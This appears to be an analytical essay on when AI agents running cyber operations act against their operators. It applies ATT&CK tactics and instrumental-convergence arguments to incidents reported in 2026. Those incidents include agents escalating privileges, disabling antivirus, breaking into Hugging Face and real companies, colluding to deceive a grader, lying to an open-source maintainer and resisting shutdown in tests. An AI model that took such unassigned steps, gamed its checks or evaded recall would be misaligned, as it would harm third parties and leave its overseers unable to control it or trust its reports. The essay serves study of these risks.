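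Most of what ATT&CK records about state hackers belongs in the upper row. The AI risk arguments are about the lower row, especially unassigned steps against the operator. An agent that wipes the ministry's backups has not acted against its own agency, though the agency may be held responsible. Governments expect some spying from each other but might treat the destruction of a ministry's records as an attack.

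OpenAI's agents took an unassigned step against a third party in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most continued. One noted that the break-in was "outside intended scope" but went on because the task seemed impossible and its peers were doing it.

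It is sometimes harder to tell whether a step was assigned. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it did. In six runs it got into the systems of three real organisations. As far as Claude could tell from its instructions, it was taking assigned steps against a make-believe target, but the systems belonged to third parties. In one of the incidents Claude eventually recognised that a system was real and did not stop. From then on it is hard to call its steps assigned, even if it would have typed the same next command without recognising this.

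The phrase "plainly included" is also open to interpretation. An order to copy a ministry's email plainly includes stealing a password, but it's unclear whether it includes breaking into the firm that maintains the ministry's mail server. A human officer who was unsure would probably ask, but an agent ordered to keep silent can't ask.

### One series of tactics, five tests

An agent can carry out the same series of tactics while obeying its instructions or while disobeying them. Suppose an agent logs in to a company's network with a guessed password (Initial Access) and gains administrator rights (Privilege Escalation). It then reads other users' credentials from a computer's memory (Credential Access), creates a spare account (Persistence) and names it after the backup service so that it looks routine (Stealth).

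In an authorised security test, the company has hired testers, who run the agent against its network. In an espionage mission, a foreign agency runs the agent against the same company. In the rogue case, the agent is the company's own office assistant and nobody asked it to do any of this. An analyst would give all three the same ATT&CK profile, and five tests separate them:

| Test | Authorised security test | Espionage mission | Rogue action |
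|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the step? | The testers, under a contract with the company | The agency | The agent |
| Whom does it work against? | Nobody, since the company agreed to it | The company, as target | The company, as operator |
| Who holds the access gained? | The testers, who report it to the company | The agency | The agent |
| Does it end with the mission? | Yes, the testers delete the spare account | When the agency chooses | Not unless somebody finds the account |
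| Would the agent give it up on command? | Yes | Yes, if the agency commands it | Perhaps not |

The company's technicians can answer few of these from their own records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack on its systems, enough to reconstruct what the intruder did. Yet as Miner notes, Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

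Knowing who chose a step doesn't settle much alone, though it is the most natural test. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the model decided what to do next while still serving the people who had started it. The agent's choice of an administrator account over some other route is a detail of the task, like a taxi driver's choice of streets to a passenger's destination.

Whether the agency or the agent holds the access depends on how the operation handles passwords. If the agent sends each stolen password to the agency's server, the agency can use it without the agent. If only the agent knows the password to the spare account, the agency can use that account only as long as the agent cooperates. The agency could require copies of every password, but sending them would create more traffic that the ministry might notice.

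An agent could pass the first four tests and fail the fifth. It could take only assigned steps, work only against the target, send everything back to the agency and still refuse to leave when recalled. Until then, its record would be identical to a loyal agent's. Asking it beforehand whether it would leave proves little, since an agent that meant to refuse would have reason to say it would obey. The agency could run drills, ordering the agent at unpredictable times to abandon a working foothold and checking from outside that it has gone. But the agency loses some access with each drill, and an agent that gives up one foothold of many may behave differently when it has to give up the last.

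The word "rogue" doesn't distinguish these cases well. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits the OpenAI agents if it means behaviour far beyond what the company intended, rather than a model that has developed malicious goals of its own. In *Rogue AI*, Furze applies the word, in quotation marks, to cases as different as an assistant that bumped a stranger off a gym's waiting list and a swarm of agents that took 2,500 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific. If somebody sent that swarm to get the records, the theft counts as espionage, and the agents did as they were told.

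### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping and infiltrating

Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) names four types to try to stop people from talking past each other. Breaking in means getting into somebody else's system without permission, and breaking out means getting out of an environment that was supposed to contain the agent. Sourbut says AI agents have already done both. The other two types are full escape, in which an agent runs beyond its operator's reach, and infiltration as an insider, in which it abuses a position of trust. Sourbut considers these still hypothetical, though perhaps near.

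An AI agent that a state assigns to break into a target's systems doesn't need to break out of its operator's systems, because the agency running it gives it outside access. A break-in is therefore weak evidence about the agent's loyalty. The absence of a breakout is also weak evidence, since an agent with permission to use the internet can exceed its task without escaping from anything. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a set of security tests, and Scientific American reports that it found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs, with no breakouts.

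Escaping fully would be easier for an agent on an offensive mission than for an office assistant. The assistant would need to find computers to run on and a way to reach them undetected. An agent that its agency has installed on captured machines abroad already has both, provided that the machines can run its model. The agency can control that agent only through whatever link remains, so the agent would have escaped as soon as it stopped responding. If the model runs on the agency's own servers instead, the agency can switch it off.

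Infiltration would be harder to recognize using ATT&CK's tactics. The agency gives its agent accounts, tools and lists of targets, and its analysts rely on the agent to report what it finds. An agent that wanted to mislead the agency would not need Initial Access or Credential Access, because it would already have the access and credentials those tactics are used to gain. It could leave out one email from a batch of thousands, and no security tool would raise an alarm.

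### How strong a thesis does the argument for catastrophe need?

Whether agents will end up in the rogue column is a matter for the convergence argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how strong that argument has to be before it supports a prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad's target is a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six steps:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
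2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth steps. If power helps with nearly every goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that doesn't make an agent want power.

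Goal Realization is the claim that certain means help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents will pursue those means. The new paper adds a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad, like nearly everyone, hopes to be paid every month, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they expect to fail and partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. Evidence that agents want some power is therefore poor evidence that they want total power.

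The usual informal defence of the strong claim is that people will soon deploy many agents with undesirable goals, and that such agents would be likely to seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad objects that these two premises need different amounts of misalignment. An agent that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The second premise requires an agent that cares far too little about whether humans lose control, or one that values some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh that loss.

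Those who expect such agents point to training that went wrong. An agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys but also learned to seek keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand instructions much better. When GPT-4o was given the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it replied that it would not infect everybody with tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons.

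That reply now looks weaker than it did, partly because GPT-4o is an old model, but also because an agent can understand that an action is wrong and still take it. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack understood that real companies lay outside their task, and continued. Axios reports that one of them stopped short of deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's infrastructure, citing "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had gained. This is roughly how Thorstad describes people, who will compromise their scruples for some gain without abandoning them.

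*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related criticism, that convergence scenarios treat an intelligent agent as a single optimiser whose one overriding goal determines all its subgoals. Evolved agents such as humans do not have a single measure of value. An agent on a state's mission must weigh at least the mission and the agency's current orders, and the convergence argument doesn't determine which it will follow when they conflict.

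Thorstad finds the formal defence no better. Under Turner and colleagues' theorem, most reward functions favour keeping options open, which implies that many agents would avoid shutdown. In Carlsmith's argument, this would help explain why an agent already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would try. The theorem also defines power only as a good position from which to achieve one's goals, which an agent could want in order to save the whales.

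The objection is a fair answer to the argument for catastrophe, but an operator has reason to worry long before humanity is at stake. An agent that resists shutdown fails the fifth test even if its only goal is to keep reading a ministry's email.

### What Gallow and Tarsney leave standing

Besides the biases Gallow found in agents with random desires, Thorstad draws on two other points from *Instrumental Divergence*. Disempowering humanity might close off options, because it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent can be biased towards keeping options open without being biased towards making them as secure as possible. In a break-in, an intruder with the first bias might leave a spare account behind, but only one with the second would try to take over the whole ministry so that nobody could ever delete the account.

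Thorstad's broader conclusion is that one cannot predict dangerous power-seeking from almost no assumptions. Such a prediction requires assumptions about what the agents want, how they learn and what their training was like. *The Veto Variable*, whose argument relies on convergence only for support, concedes that the strength of the biases is also an open question.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that the idea of power as a convergent goal has at least some truth but may not predict much, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. For example, an agent might have to choose between administrator rights at a ministry and control of 500 home routers. The ministry account would be more useful for spying, and the routers for flooding websites with traffic. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about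 agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, presumably because that would be useful for almost any goal.

### When would defying the operator pay?

Carlsmith has since tried to specify when seeking power would be rational for an AI, partly because he thinks his earlier work left the idea of convergence too vague. He sorts the conditions into three groups.

The first group concerns agency. The AI must be able to make plans and choose between them, its behaviour must follow from this planning, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider plans that involve going rogue. The second group concerns motivation. The AI must care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to acquire power and then use it. For example, breaking into extra computers might help with a coding task, but not if the task is due in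 ten minutes.

The third group concerns incentives, which Carlsmith thinks others have neglected. An AI may have some reason to seek power and a better reason not to. Carlsmith compares the AI's best rogue option with its best obedient one. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under another name. Whether she tries depends on how happy she is in her job (satisfaction), how much she wants the money on those terms (ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition) and how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion).

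As a formula, with *p* for the chance of success and initials for the other terms, going rogue pays if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S.

The left side is the value of trying, and the right side is the value of behaving. Suppose that the agency orders its agent to leave the ministry's network. The table shows whether defying the order would pay, in invented units:

| The agent's situation | p | A | I | F | S | Value of defying | Does it pay? |
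|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has already copied the few files it came for | 50% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 | −7.5 | No |
| It is halfway through an open-ended mission | 50% | 100 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 37.5 | Yes |
| The same, but it strongly dislikes disobeying | 50% | 100 | 90 | 20 | 2 | −5 | No |
| The same again, but it is almost sure to succeed | 95% | 100 | 90 | 20 | 2 | 8.5 | Yes |

The agent with an open-ended mission gains so much by continuing that an even chance of failure doesn't deter it. A strong enough dislike of disobedience does, unless success is nearly certain. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover relies on a more extreme version of something like the last row, in which a superintelligent agent could take over the world easily and in many ways. It need not fear failure, and it can probably find some route that its inhibitions don't rule out, so even a weak interest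 in power could be enough to motivate a takeover.

Carlsmith therefore thinks the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, are likely to hold by default, but he finds the case for the incentive conditions much less clear. Many useful tasks are short. He sees no strong commercial argument for building AIs with unlimited time horizons, though helping a company grow over five years does require a fairly long horizon.

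Designers can shape what an agent wants or what it can do, which Carlsmith calls motivation control and option control. Societies use both to prevent crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by putting locks on doors. Carlsmith thinks too much discussion of AI focuses on the extremes, either agents we could trust with unlimited power or defences that would hold against the worst imaginable motives.

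### A mission with no end date

The best reply to the sceptics is that people don't assign missions at random, though one can't predict much about an agent whose goals are random. If a commander orders an agent to keep the enemy's railways from moving troops until the war is won, the agent has the kind of definite goal Thorstad asks for, and access, survival and concealment are plainly useful for achieving it. Objections to counting hypothetical reward functions don't apply here, because there is only one goal and somebody chose it.

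Such an order also gives the agent a long time horizon, which most commercial tasks lack. Nobody knows when a war will end, and an agent that has stopped the trains for a month still has to stop them tomorrow. The order's scope is also wide, because railways need electricity, telephones and fuel, and run software that companies in neutral countries maintain. An agent could see action against a power station or a foreign software firm as part of the job, and the commander might call it unassigned only after it had happened.

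The mission also weakens the agent's inhibitions. A company that sells an office assistant can train it to avoid deception and break-ins, but an offensive agent has to do both, so its operator must remove or override that training. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Can AI actually go rogue* attributes the July 2026 incident to an underspecified objective and deliberately weakened guardrails, and finds no sign of independent will. That explanation is meant to be reassuring about what the agents wanted, but a loosely bounded wartime mission would deliberately combine the same two conditions. In Carlsmith's terms, the state gives up some motivation control and, by handing over hacking tools and stolen credentials, some option control too. The remaining safeguard is mainly the agent's reluctance to defy its own side.

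A recall order would test that reluctance under bad conditions, because the enemy would want to send the agent a false order to stop. The commander therefore has to tell the agent to distrust orders that might be forged. Digital signatures help, but an enemy who stole the signing key could forge those too. An agent set on finishing the job then has a motive to judge a genuine order suspicious. If it carries on, the trains stay stopped, and the commander can't easily tell whether the agent was careful or disobedient.

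Thorstad could answer that none of this amounts to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that seems right. An agent that wants to stop trains in one country has no obvious use for control over humanity. But the argument does support a narrower worry, that a state could lose control of an agent during a war and the agent could then harm neutral countries or prevent a ceasefire from taking hold. This worry doesn't depend on any claim about what nearly all agents would do.

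The larger danger depends on how many such agents there are and how much they control. Carlsmith describes a state of "global vulnerability", in which humans keep their power only because AIs choose not to take it or because people actively restrict what AIs can do. He expects this state to be much harder to avoid than a single dominant AI. If rival countries' armed forces gave thousands of agents lasting access to each other's power grids, they would be moving toward global vulnerability, even if every agent still obeyed orders.

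Some writers think events have already proved the sceptics wrong. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post about the book of the same name, describes agents inside OpenAI coordinating over the summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. If that is right, a long time horizon may matter less than Carlsmith's coding example suggests. He allows that the horizon an AI needs depends on how quickly it can gain and use power, and software can do a lot in a few hours.

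The commander could avoid much of this by setting limits at the start. The order could name the networks the agent may enter, set a date on which it must delete itself, and require it to stop if it hears nothing from headquarters for a week. The last limit doesn't rely on a recall order that the enemy could forge, but the enemy could instead end the mission by jamming the link for a week. Commanders who expect jamming will be tempted to leave out this limit.

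## Have AI agents used these tactics without being told to?

AI agents have taken many of these steps without being told to, and developers have reported cases since at least 2024. OpenAI's September 2024 system card for its model o1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a hacking exercise in which the computer that o1 had to break into had failed to start. The model explored the network and found that a configuration mistake gave it control over the system that ran the exercises. It used that control to start a new copy of the broken computer, and so got the secret text it had been sent to fetch.

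OpenAI regarded o1's behavior as harmless and close to ordinary troubleshooting. But it also wrote that when o1's goal proved impossible, the model gathered extra resources and reached the goal in an unexpected way. OpenAI said this reflected key elements of instrumental convergence and power-seeking. The operator had told o1 to carry out a break-in, but not to break into the test system itself.

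One run of a broken test is weak evidence for a general claim. The cases from 2026 are larger, and many include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Investigators have no better record of the model's motives, but it is not always reliable.

### Ordinary office work

*Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes AI agents with office jobs at a fictional firm called MegaCorp. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, built a working network for the firm and staffed it with agents based on publicly available models. None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned security or hacking.

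In one scenario, an employee asks for a date that appears only in a restricted document on the company wiki. A lead agent passes the request to an analyst agent, which reports that it has no access. The lead agent rejects this answer and repeatedly demands that the analyst try again. The analyst then finds a flaw in the wiki's software, gives itself administrator access and reads the document.

In another, an agent that runs a backup server is asked to download a file, but the antivirus program blocks the file because it is malware. The agent finds an administrator's password, raises its own permissions, switches off the antivirus and completes the download. In the third, two agents are drafting a social media post that contains a password. One objects, but the other replies that management has approved the post and that failing to finish would cost the company money. Together they get the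 password past the filter meant to stop leaks.

These are clear examples of Credential Access, Privilege Escalation, Defense Impairment and Exfiltration, and each agent used them to finish its task. How surprising they are depends on the instructions. The lead agent's instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!" and an order to have its analysts work creatively around obstacles. The backup agent's instructions included an order not to accept errors for any reason. Irregular considers such wording normal among people who build agents. An office worker given the same instructions would probably not have hacked the wiki, but the instructions do push towards actions like hacking it.

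In two of the scenarios, the agents chose the means, but the harmful goal also came from a person. An attacker who had got into the company's chat system made the download request, and a malicious user asked for the post with the password in it. The wiki case is clearer evidence because the employee's question was innocent. Even there, the analyst was following the lead agent's order to exploit vulnerabilities, though no person at the company had given that order.

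The agents also do not always behave this way. Irregular reports the behavior in "a meaningful fraction of runs" and says the backup agent will most likely give up when the antivirus blocks the file. The company cites a case from outside the laboratory as well, in which a coding agent trying to stop a web server in February 2026 ran into a login barrier, found another way to gain root privileges and used it without asking.

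### Hacking exercises that reached real systems

Irregular also built the supposedly offline exercises in which Claude models attacked real organisations. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic judged the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the match between what the models pursue and what people want from them.

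Each incident involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it found the real company online and broke in, and it took login details and several hundred rows of customer or business records from a live database. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it collected there to go further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, identified the company as real and stopped.

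Mythos 5's preparations look a lot like Bostrom's resource acquisition. It needed an account to publish the package and an email address to open the account. Getting an address seemed to require a phone number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. These failed, but it found an email provider that didn't require a number. It sought each of these things only as a step toward completing the exercise.

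Anthropic first attributed the behaviour to the models' belief, arguably a reasonable one, that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. In September it withdrew much of this explanation. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, and had searched about 481 million transcripts without finding others as severe. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm.

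Experiments support the change of view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to admit that it might do harm, but hardly changed what it did. Only unmistakable proof made it stop. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of the evidence, without the earlier events of the run, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

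The research model's good behaviour was also unreliable. When Anthropic reran its final stretch, it usually kept attacking. Opus 4.7, by contrast, seems to have been mistaken mainly about permission. It knew the company was real and assumed it was a legitimate target, and it attacked much less often once the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models tested took none in a combined 44 runs. AISI warns against counting the 19 actions as independent events, because most were parts of one sustained effort by a single agent.

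That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly called the code malicious, the agent denied it, then substituted another malicious version while claiming to have fixed an honest mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public notes offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them.

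AISI thinks the agents did all this to solve the exercise. Some had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible within the rules, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the problem properly. It is less clear whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the agent concludes that the website it is using is probably genuine, but it seems to have kept treating the developers there as characters in the exercise.

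### The message board

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must attack a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves it succeeded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best source on why they did it. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. Most transcripts were very long, so the investigators used AI agents for much of the reading and sometimes noticed those agents' errors late.

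ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. Agents stuck on such a program looked for another way to pass, and several noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. On 8 July one agent left a request for help in the store. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there, and about 1,200 eventually did.

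They quickly worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed a grader would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. So they needed to make a false solution look genuine, or to tamper with the grading. Hundreds of agents divided this work among themselves. On 10 July one found working Hugging Face credentials somebody had exposed online, and by the next afternoon most agents on the board were attacking the company. About 700 took part in all. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level control of a computer cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

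OpenAI was not running the grader that the agents expressed concern about. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

METR had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
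| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

METR did not check the labels closely. If they are roughly right, two-thirds of these agents sought more access in general, which is close to what Bostrom calls resource acquisition, but nearly all also sought access for a particular use. METR adds that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and were just looking for something interesting.

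Agents also used these tactics against their own operator, OpenAI, before the Hugging Face attack. Between 26 June and 4 July, they gained administrator rights over OpenAI's package store, created a lasting account there and installed add-ons that let them run commands. These steps are Privilege Escalation and Persistence, and no one had told the agents to do either. OpenAI found the account after the agents' traffic crashed the store. It replaced the store on 6 July, and two days later new agents were building the message board that led to the Hugging Face attack.

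The agents mostly tried to deceive automated systems rather than people. In at least 20% of the transcripts, an agent aimed to alter its own record, and in about 7% an agent faked the result of some action, though only in small trials. When the agents gave a reason, it was nearly always to fool the automated grader. They often reasoned about getting around automatic security checks but seldom about escaping human notice, although some gave their malicious files harmless-looking descriptions.

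METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that actually told one. Moral objections had only a marginal effect. One agent stayed out of the attack on the grounds that the attack was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher, which it regarded as social engineering.

The hacking exercise, in which agents are ordered to attack something, doesn't explain the earliest incidents, because the agents involved had no such orders. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet that depended on online documents it couldn't open, and it tried to break through the package store to reach the internet. Four days later, an agent that needed a file from a protein database left a note in the store asking whether any other agent had it. By late May, agents had got online through the store.

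### Tests of survival and power

The Hugging Face transcripts also contain evidence about self-preservation, and much of it points against it. Some experiments on the message board were likely to wreck the run of the agent that tried them, and agents volunteered anyway so that the others could learn from the result. One coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". Organisers looked for agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen the flag and so believed the grader would fail them. These agents thought they had almost nothing to lose. One agent with a large budget hesitated because it had more to lose, then decided that its prospects were already close to zero and agreed.

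This is roughly what we would expect from Omohundro's argument if an agent's goal is its task. Unlike the chess robot, an agent that can no longer pass its test gains nothing by continuing to run, and if it gives any weight to other copies of the same model, it may do more good by ending its run. The same reasoning made other agents cautious. One had set up a script to report back on the grader after it finished. Before submitting, it removed the script because it estimated the risk of spoiling its own result at perhaps more than 20% and the chance that the script would help at under 5%.

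Researchers have also tested for the subgoals directly, using a 2025 set of tasks called InstrumentalEval that looks for signs that a model is pursuing them. They expected models trained mainly by rewarding results, such as o1, to be more likely to pursue the subgoals than models trained on people's ratings of their answers, so they compared the two. In their early experiments, a model that had to make money also tried to copy itself.

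The best-known experiments on shutdown come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Its researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they had finished. When the instructions said to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 interfered with it in 7 of 100 runs. Without that instruction, o3 interfered in 79 of 100. Later tests covered more models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, and the rate of interference reached 97% in the worst conditions.

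Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous because they told the models both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without stating which took priority. When the two researchers specified that the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared. Palisade replied, in part, that models also resisted more when told they would never run again, which has nothing to do with the maths. Both findings could be true. The model had only a few problems left, so it needed to keep running only long enough to finish a short task. The experiments therefore give little evidence about an agent with a goal that lasts for years.

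Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that several models in Apollo Research's tests deceived their overseers and tried to exfiltrate their own weights, and that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail when its goals conflicted with its company's plans. These are the clearest examples of self-preservation and goal-content protection so far, but researchers had set up the situations to encourage this behaviour.

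Huang and colleagues tested whether such warning signs predict harmful behavior. They ran 13 models through 29 tasks and scored each model on its motives (including self-preservation and power-seeking), its ability to do harm and its ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because they reasoned that a model lacking any one of these traits is not very dangerous. They then placed the models in 400 simulated cases that invited them to pursue a harmful aim without a monitor noticing. The combined score correlated at 0.84 with how often each model did so, and at 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios.

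The first figure comes from only 13 models, and the same team designed the score and the scenarios around the same three factors, so some agreement is unsurprising. The comparison between models of similar ability is more informative. GPT-5.2 failed relatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro more often, mainly because they differed in evading monitors. Versions of the Qwen models that reasoned before answering were more capable but also scored worse on motives.

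In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about what tests can show. They graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 on whether each study measured what it claimed to, tested broadly enough and would hold outside the laboratory. They rate self-preservation "weakly plausible", their term for evidence that points towards a property but has serious flaws. For autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running, they found two studies that disagree. No study did well on realism, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that one could, because nobody can responsibly let a model escape as a test.

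The 2026 incidents partly fill that gap, because the websites and the victims were real. There is now good evidence from outside artificial settings that agents will take access they were not given, but no comparable evidence of an agent resisting shutdown.

### The cases compared

The table matches each case to ATT&CK's tactics and Bostrom's subgoals.

| Case | Main tactics | What the agent had to do | Subgoal served | Evidence of motive |
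|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1's exercise (2024) | Discovery, Privilege Escalation | Break into a test computer | Resource acquisition | OpenAI's account of one run |
| MegaCorp's wiki | Discovery, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation | Find a date | Resource acquisition | The agents' messages to each other |
| MegaCorp's backup server | Credential Access, Privilege Escalation, Defense Impairment | Download a file, at an attacker's request | Resource acquisition | The agent's stated reason, urgency |
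| MegaCorp's social media | Stealth, Exfiltration | Draft a post, at a malicious user's request | None | The agents' argument about money |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Initial Access, Credential Access, Collection | Attack a fictional company | Resource acquisition | Its reasoning, and reruns with hints about permission |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Resource Development, Initial Access, Credential Access | Attack a fictional company | Resource acquisition | Its reasoning, and reruns with altered evidence |
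| AISI's tests | Resource Development, Initial Access, Stealth | Solve a simulated network | Resource acquisition | Its reasoning, which AISI finds mixed |
| OpenAI's agents | Nearly all, including Persistence and Lateral Movement | Attack a test program through one flaw | Resource acquisition, learning about the grader | Labelled reasons of 100 agents |
| Palisade's shutdown tests | Defense Impairment, loosely | Solve maths problems | Self-preservation until the task ends | Rates that change with the wording |

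In every row, the agent had a legitimate task, or believed it did, and took the unassigned steps to complete it. No row shows an agent protecting its goals from its operator. The list is also biased towards hacking, because developers run hacking tests often, with the usual safeguards off, and have lately been searching their records for cases like these.

### Why did they do it?

If unclear instructions fully explained the behaviour, clearer ones would end it, and in some cases they nearly do. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it had reason to think it lacked permission, and DeepMind researchers stopped the interference with shutdown by changing the wording. AISI and Anthropic had both failed to say which systems were off limits.

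But ExploitGym's instructions did require agents to use the intended flaw, and its agents understood this well enough to spend days trying to hide that they had broken the rule. They also recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. Mythos 5 kept going despite growing evidence that its victims were real. A sentence about scope is easy to add and would have helped in several of these tests, but it would not have stopped agents that already knew the limits and ignored them.

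Score-seeking fits those agents better. Training usually rewards a model for passing an automatic check, so a model may learn to care about passing the check rather than about what the check is meant to measure. This would explain why the agents focused so much on the grader. It would also explain why they tried to doctor the record of their actions but left their reasoning untouched, even though they admitted everything in it. METR suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

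An agent that cared only about its score, however, would have let other agents do the work and take the risks. METR looked for such free-riding and didn't notice any. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help their own results, and some ruined their own runs to help the group. Many of the agents that ruined their runs believed their score was already lost, so they gave up little, but that doesn't explain why they helped. Score-seeking also doesn't explain MegaCorp well, because nobody was scoring the agents there, unless a habit of pleasing a grader had carried over from training.

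OpenAI's investigation concluded that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, and that in one training run agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The research model behind most of the attack was in training while agents were using the first message boards, so it may have learned there that looking for other agents is useful. One researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations.

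The differences between models support the same conclusion. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, while most other models never did on the same exercises. When Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, that model took a severely harmful step about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The forbidden step was equally useful to every model, so its usefulness can't explain the difference.

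Anthropic's search for the origin of the habit was less conclusive. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training runs, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training exercises were not directly rewarding it. Adding more exercises that teach good conduct reduced it. METR had no mandate to examine OpenAI's training, so the account of that training is OpenAI's own.

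The remaining explanation, and the one that interests convergence theorists, is that the agents took these steps because they were useful. A good deal of evidence supports it. Agents sought access when it would help, stopped trying to survive when survival no longer helped, and in at least one case weighed a risk against a benefit and backed off. An important coordinator on the message board seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once it found no link between Hugging Face and the programs it had to attack. Anthropic looked for goals beyond the assigned task and found none.

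Usefulness could also explain the MegaCorp and spreadsheet cases, where there was no hacking to do. In each of these cases the agent met an obstacle to finishing its task. Irregular compares an "access denied" message to a puzzle that a security researcher can't leave alone, and expects models that have absorbed the same knowledge to react similarly. But an agent might behave like that by calculation or by reflex, and the record of a single run often doesn't show which.

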